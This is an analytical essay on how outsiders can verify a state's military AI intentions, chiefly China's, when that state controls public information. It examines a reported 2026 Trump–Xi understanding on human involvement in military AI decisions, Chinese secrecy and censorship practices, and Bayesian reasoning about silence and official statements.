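# Verifying a state's military AI intentions when it controls public discourse

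## What a promise about military AI says, and what can be checked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones and advise commanders, and governments want to know how far their rivals intend to take it. Most of the evidence available to outsiders is public, including speeches, military journals, research papers, patents, purchase notices and satellite pictures. Intentions are hardest to judge when a state controls what its citizens may publish, because the government then chooses much of the evidence about itself. Researchers and diplomats have argued most about China, which has also joined a recent promise about military AI, at least according to the American account.

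### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He described it in more than one way, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the presidents "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

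The wordings promise different things. The first covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, even how to route a supply lorry. The later ones cover only "major" actions, and the last applies only to the moment of launch, so an army could keep the last promise while routinely breaking the first. Bessent defined neither "major" nor "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A verifier would have to break the understanding into narrower claims before testing any of it.

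VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump's accounts are vaguer than his Treasury secretary's. At a White House briefing on 20 November he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which puts the agreement in the future. WGCU's public-radio report of the briefing, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, he also told NBC that both leaders thought guardrails were a good thing, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

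China's state news agency, Xinhua, published its account on the afternoon of the meeting. In that account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) attribute one sentence on AI to Xi: China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The same sentence appears in English in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and, via Reuters, in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). It contains nothing about armed forces, weapons or military decisions. Yang and Wang report it among Xi's own remarks, and the only undertaking they list under what both sides agreed is to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of "constructive strategic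 stability".

Bessent described a specific undertaking by two presidents about military operations, while Xinhua recorded a general wish by one of them that AI stay under human control. The accounts are compatible, since a government that wants all AI under human control presumably wants military AI there too.

### Two earlier agreements

In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). This statement is much more precise than Bessent's because it names one decision and one class of weapon, leaving no room for argument about what counts as major. But it came without any means of checking, and it covers only the final decision. War on the Rocks points out that AI can affect that decision even if a human makes it, because early-warning software may report an attack that is not happening,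 and software that drafts options for a leader may favour the more escalatory ones. A state could use both kinds of software without breaking the 2024 promise.

The second agreement came out of Trump and Xi's meeting at the White House on 24 September 2026. The American readout announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the purpose was to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*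 (2026). War on the Rocks finds no verification or enforcement in either the dialogue or the channel, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces.

Xi may have agreed to more in Shenzhen in November than Xinhua printed, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a military one. The September record favours the second explanation, though it doesn't settle the matter. In Xinhua's account of the September talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), Xi already calls for human control of AI in nearly the same terms, so the line in the November account doesn't indicate anything new. The White House also claimed after the September meeting that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two months later, in Yang and Wang's account, Trump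 speaks of super intelligence (超级智能) but Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence (人工智能). The difference is small, but it shows an American description of a joint agreement going further than the Chinese text, with the same two governments and on the same subject.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent listed "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" among the topics for the new dialogue. Human control was therefore on the American agenda before the presidents met. That makes it more likely that someone raised it at the meeting, but it also means that Bessent arrived expecting to hear about it.

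The number of news reports adds nothing to the evidence, because TechRadar, VOA and Reuters all relied on one CNBC interview. TechRadar nonetheless opens by stating as fact that the two countries "have agreed". The person interviewed belonged to one of the two delegations, and he counted the agreement among the major achievements of a trip from which, according to WGCU, Trump brought home few tangible results.

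### The basic terms

It is easy to confuse what an army owns, what it plans and what it has promised. An imaginary drone that can find a vehicle and attack it without instructions helps to distinguish the three.

*Open sources* are information that anyone may lawfully obtain. Examples include a notice from a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, requesting bids on target-recognition software, and a commercial satellite image of the airfield where the unit keeps its drones. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

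*Capability* is what a state's people, equipment and systems can do. If a drone can still strike after it loses the radio link to its operator, its owner has the capability to attack without a human decision. *Intention* is what a government has decided or is disposed to do. Two armies may have identical drones, but one may order them to fly home when the link fails, while the other may have decided to let them continue and fire in a war. Taking a drone apart would not reveal which army owned it. *Conduct* is what a state observably does, including what it builds, buys, trains with and deploys. If a brigade jams its own radio links in an exercise and lets its drones continue their attack, that conduct is better evidence of intention than the drone alone.

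*Dual use* means usable for both civilian and military purposes. A program that recognises lorries in aerial photographs may serve both a traffic authority and an artillery battery. War on the Rocks gives dual use as one reason why AI is difficult to bring under arms control: cheating is hard to detect, and states are unwilling to disclose what they have.

*Monitoring* is collecting information on what a party does, and *verification* is judging from that information whether the party keeps an agreement. Taking weekly photographs of the drone base is monitoring. If the photographs show drones taking off with no control vehicle nearby, judging whether this breaks a promise to keep humans "involved" is verification. The photographs alone are not enough to decide, because the operator may be a thousand kilometres away, using a satellite link, or the promise may require only that an officer approved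 the mission beforehand.

As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding restricts the two countries' future conduct but not their capabilities, and neither country agreed to give up any autonomous weapons.

### Why treaties limit things and acts

Arms-control treaties mostly regulate weapons and actions rather than intentions. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not require either to renounce any plan for using them. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union regulated actions, such as how warships manoeuvre when they meet. An outsider may be able to count warheads or watch a ship's course.

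Intentions are much harder to check. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, explains why outsiders struggle to learn Beijing's long-range goals in *Deciphering China's Intentions*, an essay published in The Asan Forum around 2019. A very small circle makes the pivotal decisions, and outsiders could be highly confident about its intentions only with a listener inside the leadership's compound in Beijing. Its goals can also change faster than any plan. Hardly anyone in 1975 could have predicted China's goals for 1985, because Deng Xiaoping turned the country towards market reform in 1978. Xi had named no successor when Wuthnow wrote, and whoever follows him could take a different course.

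A state may also not have formed an intention yet. In 2017 the Chinese Communist Party set a goal of having "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. Wuthnow writes that this could mean having the most modern equipment, being able to beat the United States in a regional war, being able to operate all over the world, or something else. He doubts that outsiders can tell which, and leaves open whether senior officials know. He thinks nobody has probably set precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year plan.

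This last difficulty is probably worse for AI than for ships. A naval planner knows roughly what an aircraft carrier will be able to do in ten years, but nobody knows that about software. China may not yet have decided whether to let machines launch attacks in 2035, and the same is true of the United States.

Some treaties do take purpose into account. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers poisons that industry uses every day, so its definition of a chemical weapon depends partly on what the owner intends to do with the substance. But the same clause requires the types and quantities of the chemical to be consistent with a permitted purpose, and an inspector can examine both. Nobody has yet found an equally convenient quantity to check for AI. Computing power is perhaps the nearest, but it is a poor guide to what a program is for.

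### What a state says, builds and does

If no one can observe an intention directly, it has to be inferred. Wuthnow sorts the publicly available evidence for such inferences into what a state says, what it builds and what it does. He wrote about China's strategic goals in general and did not discuss military AI, but his categories can be applied to it fairly easily.

China's public statements range from party documents and leaders' speeches down to a large literature by academics and think-tank experts, who may or may not know what the leadership is thinking. The official texts are seldom written mainly to inform foreigners, which weakens them as evidence. Wuthnow observes that when the party's 2017 report declared its resolve to defeat Taiwanese independence, the declaration may have served both to deter politicians in Taipei and to satisfy nationalists at home. Xi's sentence about keeping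 AI under human control also has more than one audience. It is a message to Washington, and it presents China to everyone else as a responsible power, which would be useful to Beijing whatever the PLA was planning.

Outsiders can learn a surprising amount about what China builds. John Costello and Joe McReynolds worked out the structure of the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then its branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, partly from bidding and tender documents online. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington used satellite images to follow the construction of artificial islands in the South China Sea. But states also build things for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Wuthnow gives the example of rivalry among the services. The Chinese navy has stressed long-range missions, which require expensive carriers and cruisers. The air force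 has bought bombers for work over water, traditionally the navy's business, and the army, anxious about its budget, has emphasised how central it would be to a Taiwan campaign. Similarly, a PLA service that buys AI for its command posts could be preparing to delegate decisions to it, or could be showing enthusiasm for "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its operations and command, at a time when doing so attracts money.

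Even China's actions are an imperfect guide to its leaders' intentions, because the leaders do not choose everything that their forces do. A dangerous encounter between aircraft may be the fault of a badly trained or reckless pilot. Wuthnow reasonably adds that ignorance in Beijing becomes less believable once the behaviour is repeated and the press reports it. With AI, conduct could depart from orders without anyone being reckless. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders without clearly defined limits could come to rely on the machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. If officers at a headquarters approved every recommendation within seconds, humans would be "involved", but probably not in the sense that either president meant. This could happen without anyone in Beijing planning it.

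The same three kinds of evidence exist for the United States, in greater quantity. Wuthnow thought that Chinese observers could read American intentions far more precisely than Americans could read China's, because American strategy papers, budgets, deployments and political disputes are much more open. That is surely right in general, but on the Shenzhen understanding a Chinese analyst has only an interview with the Treasury secretary and some loose remarks by the president, and would struggle to say what the United States has committed to do.

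### From conduct to intention

Evidence of one kind is most useful as a check on another. In 2015 Xi pledged that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands, a contested group in the South China Sea. That pledge ruled out putting military equipment on the islands, and satellite pictures soon showed equipment there. The pictures proved that China had broken the pledge, but not that Xi was lying in 2015, because he may have changed his mind afterwards. The difference matters to a negotiator deciding how far to trust Xi's next promise, though a naval planner can ignore it.

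Analysts can also check whether a state is doing what an intention would require. An invasion of Taiwan needs ships that can land an army. Wuthnow noted that Chinese shipbuilding did not then appear suited to a major landing, and the Pentagon's 2019 report on China's military found no indication that the landing fleet was expanding significantly. In 2019, this was fair evidence against a plan to invade soon. It was not evidence about whether China's leaders would have liked to invade, and it does not describe the fleet of 2026. If China had had the ships, they would have been weaker evidence of a plan to invade than they seem, because a government that only wanted to frighten Taiwan or an army that wanted a larger budget would also have built them.

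If a verifier observes something that a state's professed intention rules out, that is strong evidence against the intention. Not finding something the intention requires is also strong evidence against it, but only if the verifier could have expected to see it. Finding what the intention requires is weaker evidence in its favor, because other intentions usually require the same equipment. If the verifier finds nothing that the intention rules out, the state may be acting in good faith, it may be concealing violations, or it may not yet have had occasion to break its promise.

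That last possibility is the most troublesome for a promise about military AI. Satellites could show that the Spratly pledge had been broken. A promise that no machine will launch a major operation could hold through decades of peace and then be broken within hours, inside a command post that no foreigner can enter. Outsiders cannot confirm that Xi or Trump intends to keep a human in charge at that point. They can only infer it by checking whether each country's forces buy, train and organise themselves in ways that such an intention would require or rule out.

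## How state control decides what outsiders can read

An army leaves records when it buys equipment, trains and reorganises, and in China officials decide which of them foreigners can see. If engineers at a military laboratory in the eastern Chinese city of Hefei wrote a program that let a drone choose its own target after losing its radio link, their work might produce a test report, a patent, a journal article on the underlying mathematics, an order for chips and a story praising the work in a military newspaper. Each of these would have to be approved by several sets of officials before anyone in Washington could read it, and some of those officials add material as well as remove it.

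### Secrecy in the laboratory

Outsiders will probably never see a test report on a Chinese military AI system. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. In practice the category is wider, according to Vincent Brussee's *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), a Leiden University study. Information can count as a state secret without a label if it could relate to national security. The 2024 revision, in force since 1 May of that year, also added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but still need protection. The law does not clearly define them, according to Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*. An engineer who can't tell whether a result is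 a work secret therefore has a good reason not to publish it.

A patent normally gives an inventor a monopoly in return for publishing the invention, but China also grants secret patents. Under its 2004 regulations on defence patents, a separate patent office handles inventions that matter to defence and need secrecy, and inventions classed as top secret can't be patented. The office announces declassified patents in an internal bulletin. A foreigner who searches China's public patent records for military AI will therefore mostly find inventions that officials did not think needed secrecy.

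The engineers could tell a foreign colleague about their work, so the state controls people too. Rules in force since September 2024 set out how employers must manage staff before, during and after they hold jobs involving state secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). Civilian academics have needed their university's approval for foreign trips and collaborations since 2016, and universities began applying the rule to online events in 2020, according to *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) by the former Pentagon analyst Jonah Victor. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The newspaper described this as guidance rather than a formal ban.

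### Review before publication

The journal article has a better chance of reaching outsiders than the test report, but someone has to clear it first. China Services Info's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* explains that the 2024 law applies secrecy duties to every step of putting information online, from production to dissemination. Institutions are supposed to review material before they release it, but in December 2024 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, complained on social media that some had not done so properly. Arran Hope quotes the complaint in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation. Some of what foreigners know about the PLA has presumably reached them through such lapses, and that material is valuable because nobody selected it for them.

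A reviewer also judges one document at a time, while a foreign analyst may combine thousands. A single order for chips reveals very little, but several years of orders may show which units are building what. Brussee cites a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state secrecy administration, which warned that big data was blurring the line between confidential and ordinary information. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government bodies to guard against leaks through the aggregation of data they had published. Nobody can know in advance which harmless document will reveal something sensitive when combined with others, so the easiest way to comply is to publish less.

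Chinese ministries released 88% of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022, according to Victor, who cites the Berlin research institute MERICS. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* names geopolitical tension as a principal cause of the disappearing data, because officials fear that foreigners will use the data to harm China's development or discredit its policies. MERICS found that by early 2024 the science ministry had still not released its five-year plan for technology and innovation, and the Supreme People's Court had cut the number of verdicts it put online by 63%. The missing plan is the more serious loss for anyone studying AI, since it would have set out official priorities for the technology before the results appeared in weapons.

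### What people may post

Military enthusiasts in China have long photographed new aircraft and ships and posted the pictures online, and foreign analysts have relied heavily on these pictures. On 8 February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published rules on online military information, which took effect on 1 March. Ten bodies issued the rules, including the intelligence ministry and the Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission, the party organ that commands the PLA.

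The banned subjects include deployments, training, weapons performance, the inside of military factories and civilian products that bear on how weapons perform. Jennifer Chang's summary in *China's New Rules for Publishing Military Information Online* (2025) also lists experts who develop "cutting-edge technologies and models". ("Models" here probably means types of equipment, not AI models.) Almost any post about the Hefei laboratory would break one of these bans. Former soldiers may no longer give interviews or publish articles as military personnel. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) predicted that the rules would reduce the supply of images and maps showing Chinese forces. In August 2025 the regulator publicised cases against military-themed accounts, and in October it announced the results of a further investigation (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China issued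 the results of an investigation*).

The same rules also set out what people should promote. Article 11 lists 11 kinds of approved content, beginning with Xi Jinping's political thought and his thought on strengthening the military, and including the armed forces' modernisation and contribution to world peace. Article 13 forbids posts that question the party's absolute control of the army. A public argument among Chinese officers about whether machines should make decisions in war would be useful to a verifier. The rules do not explicitly forbid that argument, but officers having it online would need to avoid undisclosed information, weapons performance and anything that made the PLA look bad.

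Chinese censors left much criticism online, at least in the early 2010s. In a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which were later deleted. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to disappear than other posts. Censors targeted posts that might lead people to act together, for example in a protest, even when the posts supported the government. A complaint that stays online is therefore not necessarily an official plant. But the study predates most of Xi's tightening, and it covered ordinary politics rather than weapons, where secrecy alone is reason enough to delete a post. Victor adds that much candid discussion has since moved from Weibo, a public platform, to private WeChat groups that outsiders can't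 read.

Victor cites Pan's finding that the party has also had state organisations fabricate posts under the guise of ordinary people. He reports quantitative evidence from Lu Yingdan and colleagues that the regulator encourages Western posts hostile to China to spread there, apparently because they support the party's claim that foreign countries are trying to contain China. A foreigner who reads Chinese social media to learn what the public thinks of autonomous weapons may instead be reading opinions that officials want the public to hold.

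### Shutting out foreign readers

In March 2023 the regulator told Chinese data companies to restrict overseas access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in Schneider and Zhang (2023), *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*. The newspaper's sources, who had consulted Chinese authorities, said that work by two Washington research groups had alarmed senior officials. One was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose 2022 paper *Silicon Twist* used PLA purchase records to study the army's access to American-designed chips. The other was the Center for a New American Security. Its work that caused alarm included 2019 testimony to a congressional commission, in which Elsa Kania described what each branch of the Chinese armed forces was doing with AI.

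If the sources were right, research on Chinese military AI helped close the records it depended on. But the sources were anonymous, and the restrictions had other causes. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* traces the restrictions to September 2022 rules that required official review of major data exports. Victor thinks the government should consider protecting fragile open sources as it protects secret ones. That would keep some records open longer but make it harder for readers to check claims based on them.

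The best-known loss of access involved the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database, which had about 1,600 institutional users outside the mainland. In April 2023 it cut foreign subscribers off from theses, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks. The company database Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number, and its competitor Tianyancha blocked foreign internet addresses. Researchers used virtual private networks to appear to be in China, or bought copies on the shopping site Taobao. CNKI restored some access in 2024, but Victor found that some journals related to national security remained closed, so foreigners may still be missing articles that bear on military AI.

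The workarounds carry some risk. Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego told The China Project that reading a publicly available document could count as a national security offence under China's revised anti-espionage law. He thought a government worried about certain data should simply take it down.

### Government sites that do not load

Brussee measured a different barrier, whether Chinese government websites open outside mainland China. In November 2025, he tried to open all 13,508 sites in China's official register of government websites through home internet connections in 14 places around the world. He included Shanghai as a baseline to separate blocked sites from broken ones, and gave each site three attempts of 15 seconds. From Shanghai, 91.3% opened normally, compared with 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. Fewer than half opened from everywhere else, with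 a low of 46.7% from the Netherlands.

Only a small part of the gap was certainly deliberate. Between 5.5% and 7% of sites received the request and refused it, usually with the standard "forbidden" message. For another 2.8%, the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address withheld that address from servers outside China. These two methods blocked access from the United States to 1,125 sites, or 8.3%. Brussee estimates that the true share is closer to 10.5%, because some of the sites he couldn't reach would presumably have refused him too.

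A far larger group, 38% to 40%, timed out. Brussee thinks most of these failures come from poor connections. He traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial office in Shaanxi and found that it passed back and forth between Chinese data centres until it failed. Time-outs were most common at prefecture-level governments far from the main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They were not especially common in Xinjiang or Tibet, where a government would have had most reason to block access deliberately. A researcher who can't open a city's page on its drone industry should therefore try from Hong Kong or the mainland before concluding that anyone has hidden it.

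Brussee attributes the deliberate blocking to cybersecurity, a term that Chinese officials use broadly to cover hacking, damage to public opinion and foreigners' mining of public data. Since 2019 the State Council's General Office has inspected government websites every year, and the results count towards officials' promotions. A site that leaks state secrets fails automatically, so an official who publishes too much can lose a promotion. Blocking foreign readers carries no such risk, because inspectors check that pages load quickly inside China but not that they load abroad.

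The pattern of blocking fits this account fairly well, since one central order would probably have produced more uniform results. Anhui, the province that contains Hefei, has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and Henan also blocks on a large scale, while most provinces block only sporadically. Jiangxi blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. The national legislature blocked access from most of the world for three days in May 2024. But Brussee calls his evidence circumstantial because no public Chinese policy mentions the practice, though he concedes that officials would be unlikely to announce such a policy. Defence against attacks also explains some of the blocking, because in 2019 slightly under half of the attacks that flood Chinese sites with traffic came from abroad.

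His sample consists of government websites, not the PLA's own publications, so it bears on military AI indirectly, through provincial technology plans, subsidies and notices to companies. Anhui's blocking may matter out of proportion to its share of the total, because iFlytek, one of China's larger AI companies, is based there, in Hefei.

### Missing doctrine

Even with a perfect connection, foreigners would not get an up-to-date account of how the PLA intends to fight. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society reviewed the main texts in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (July 2026).

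| Publication | What it offers | What Morris found |
|---|---|---|
| *Science of Military Strategy* | Strategy, as PLA officers study it | The most authoritative edition dates from 2013; the 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier thinking |
| *Science of Campaigns* | How the PLA would run a blockade or an island landing | It dates from 2006 and takes no account of AI or autonomous weapons |
| Joint operations guidelines | Current rules for combining the services | The Central Military Commission issued them on a trial basis in 2020; the full text is not public |
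| *China Military Science* | A leading journal of military thought | It appears no longer to be available to the public |
| *Air Force News*, *People's Navy* | Detail on individual services | The PLA removed access several years ago |
| *PLA Daily* | Training, politics and strategy | It remains open but has little specific on how new technology would work in war |

The gap is widest on the subject of the Shenzhen understanding. To learn whether a PLA commander must approve each attack by an autonomous drone, an outsider would look first in the campaign doctrine, but the only authoritative public version is 20 years old. Chinese officers told Morris at an unofficial meeting that no new edition of *Science of Military Strategy* was coming.

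Some material is missing for reasons other than secrecy. Victor notes that newspapers published by the seven military regions disappeared because Xi abolished the regions when he reorganised the PLA. The joint operations guidelines have the word "trial" in their title, so the PLA may have withheld them partly because it had not finalised them. Much is still available, and Morris says Chinese social media accounts, including those of the PLA's regional commands, provide some of the best current information on exercises and new equipment.

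### Exaggeration

Chang concludes that Beijing wants to conceal weaknesses as well as advances, so the hidden part of the record is not always the alarming part. If the Hefei drone hit the wrong vehicle and crashed during its trials, the rules of February 2025 would keep that off the internet, just as they would hide a success. The rules also encourage people to publicise the army's modernisation, so a foreign reader might see a cheerful article about intelligent drones and never hear of the crash.

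A government may also publicise military information. Chang expects that China may keep broadcasting its capabilities, "either realistic or exaggerated", to intimidate Taiwan. Victor recalls that in Xi's first term Beijing became more open about military affairs to win public support for modernisation, and tolerated a lively community of amateur defence analysts. It has since become secretive even about routine exercises. An analyst comparing the two periods might mistake this secrecy for a decline in PLA activity.

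The bias therefore depends on the intended reader and what the government wants from that reader. A weapon meant to frighten Taiwan may look better in the open record than it is, while one meant to surprise the US Navy may not appear at all. Promises about human control are also hard to verify, because the officials who publish them can remove a soldier's account of actual practice. No fixed correction will deal with both exaggeration and concealment, so analysts have to weigh each statement with its audience in mind.

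### The United States and Russia

The American government also withholds information. It classifies weapons programmes and intelligence, and Brussee notes that it blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of government and military sites. It has also made Chinese sources harder for its own citizens to use. For decades, libraries and universities could get translations of foreign newspapers and speeches from the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service. The CIA ended this public service in 2013, and Morris wants Congress to revive it at the Library of Congress. Some removals are unrelated to military secrets. In February 2025, the Pentagon ordered its components to take down articles, photographs and videos promoting diversity, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Pentagon Releases Digital Content Refresh Memorandum* (2025).

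The US executive branch does not control what others disclose about the military. Congress holds public hearings on the defence budget and can demand unclassified reports. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. A Chinese analyst could follow that dispute in the newspapers. Staff at the Chinese company iFlytek would probably not write such a letter about the PLA, and a Chinese newspaper would be even less likely to print it.

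This openness has limits, because Americans with security clearances can go to prison for leaking and a company's engineers may not know what a classified customer does with their software. The public record is probably good on which AI programmes the Pentagon pays for but poor on how a particular system behaves on a secret mission. An outsider checking the Shenzhen understanding would need both kinds of information. Still, an American official who described a programme falsely would risk being exposed by a senator, a reporter or a disgruntled engineer, and a Chinese official faces much less of that risk.

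Russia is closer to China in what it permits. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, it made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Many Russian government sites also began to refuse foreign visitors that year, which Brussee attributes to the heavy attacks on them. But Ukraine can take apart the Russian drones that come down on its territory and publish what it finds. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so foreigners have had no such opportunity to examine its newest weapons. Although the Kremlin has hardly been more open than Beijing about military AI, outsiders may know more about Russian equipment in this area than Chinese equipment.

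### What secrecy costs Beijing

In 2023, CSET analysts who had lost access to Chinese data argued in Time that the loss would hurt China. They wrote that poor data would strengthen the loudest and least careful voices in Washington and make China's competitors more likely to assume the worst. Among other historical examples, they cited Iraq, where American officials treated a reported purchase of 100,000 aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme that later proved to have been overstated. The analysts had an obvious interest in getting their data back, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

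Morris has seen something similar in war games. Colleagues playing China proposed attacking civilians in Japan or the Philippines early in a conflict, or launching nuclear weapons first. He thought this contradicted China's past behaviour and its doctrinal texts, which describe a more calculated approach to escalation. He believed the players were imagining what Americans would do in China's position. Games are weak evidence about real governments, however, and he relies on doctrinal texts that he considers out of date.

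In his real-world cases, however, the Americans underestimated China. In 2021 China tested a nuclear-capable missile that circled the globe, and American intelligence officials were surprised by how advanced it was. They were also slow to foresee the scale of China's nuclear build-up, and Victor notes that the Pentagon had to raise its projection of the arsenal in 2023. Secrecy seems to make foreign governments more likely to estimate too high or too low, and being surprised by an underestimate then gives them a reason to assume more next time.

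Beijing may think secrecy is worthwhile, since it denies an adversary useful information and an uncertain adversary may be more cautious. But secrecy hurts China more when it wants credit for restraint. If the PLA required an officer to approve every drone strike, the best evidence would be in training manuals, exercise reports and soldiers' complaints about the delay. China's rules keep most of that material from foreigners, so they have very little evidence to support Xi's assurance.

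## Weighing official statements and silence

If an analyst searches the Chinese record for a weapon and finds nothing, that is evidence that the weapon doesn't exist, though perhaps very weak evidence. Its strength depends on how likely such a weapon would be to stay out of the record if it existed. Analysts can use Bayes' rule to express this precisely and to assess how strongly an official promise counts as evidence.

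### How much silence is worth

Suppose an analyst in Washington wants to know whether the PLA has a secret programme to let drones choose their own targets. She starts with a rough probability, based on what she already knows, and changes it as evidence comes in. The rule for changing it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are those an analyst held before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those she should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally likely either way.

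A search that finds no trace of a military AI programme is good evidence against one in a fairly open country, but almost worthless under strict censorship. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an analyst gives the programme a 20% chance of existing, which means odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). She searches journals, tenders and news reports and finds nothing, as we assume she always would if there were no programme. In a fairly open country, a programme might stay hidden 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3 and her odds fall to 0.075, a probability of about 7%. Under strict censorship, it might stay hidden 90% of the time, so the ratio is 0.9 and her odds fall only to 0.225, a probability of about 18%.

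Silence doesn't point to guilt in either case, because finding nothing never raises the probability above 20%. But silence can point to guilt when it is new. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, which had been a lively subject two years before. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a Soviet bomb project. Physicists who had lost interest would not all have stopped publishing at once, so the silence was much more likely with a secret programme than without one. An analyst can make this inference only if she knows what the journals used to print.

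Assuming that there are no false traces is also too generous, because governments sometimes advertise weapons they don't have. If a trace would appear 5% of the time without any programme, finding one in the open country raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to 78%. In the censored country, her estimate rises only to 33%, because a real programme there would seldom leave a trace, so a larger share of the traces she finds would be false.

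### Ten newspapers under one censor

Checking more outlets may not give the analyst more evidence, because one censor may have decided for all of them. Suppose she finds ten Chinese outlets silent, and each had a 90% chance of silence even if the programme existed. If the outlets decided independently, the chance of all ten being silent would be about 35% (0.9 multiplied ten times), and her 20% estimate that the programme exists would fall to about 8%. But if a single instruction silenced every outlet, the other nine add nothing to the first, and her estimate should stay at 18%, the figure for one silent outlet.

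Real editors have some freedom, so the true figure may lie between the two, though probably far from the middle. Suppose the censor bans the topic 85% of the time and, when he doesn't, each editor leaves it out a third of the time for their own reasons. Any one outlet is then silent 90% of the time, as before. All ten are silent about 85% of the time, nearly always because of the ban, and the probability falls to 17.5%, less than one percentage point below what it was after reading one newspaper.

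A source outside the censor's control would help far more. If commercial satellites would miss the programme's test site half the time and they also show nothing, the probability drops to about 10%.

### Cheap talk

The same rule applies to statements. A government that meant to keep AI under human control would probably say so, but so would one that only wanted the credit. If the first would say it 95% of the time and the second 90%, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and an analyst who began with a 50% probability that the government was sincere should end at 51%. Xi's sentence about human control is roughly this sort of evidence, as was his 2015 pledge about the Spratly Islands.

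Economists call such a statement cheap talk because it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information. In their model, one party knows a fact and another must act on it, and how much information gets through depends on how far apart the two parties' interests are.

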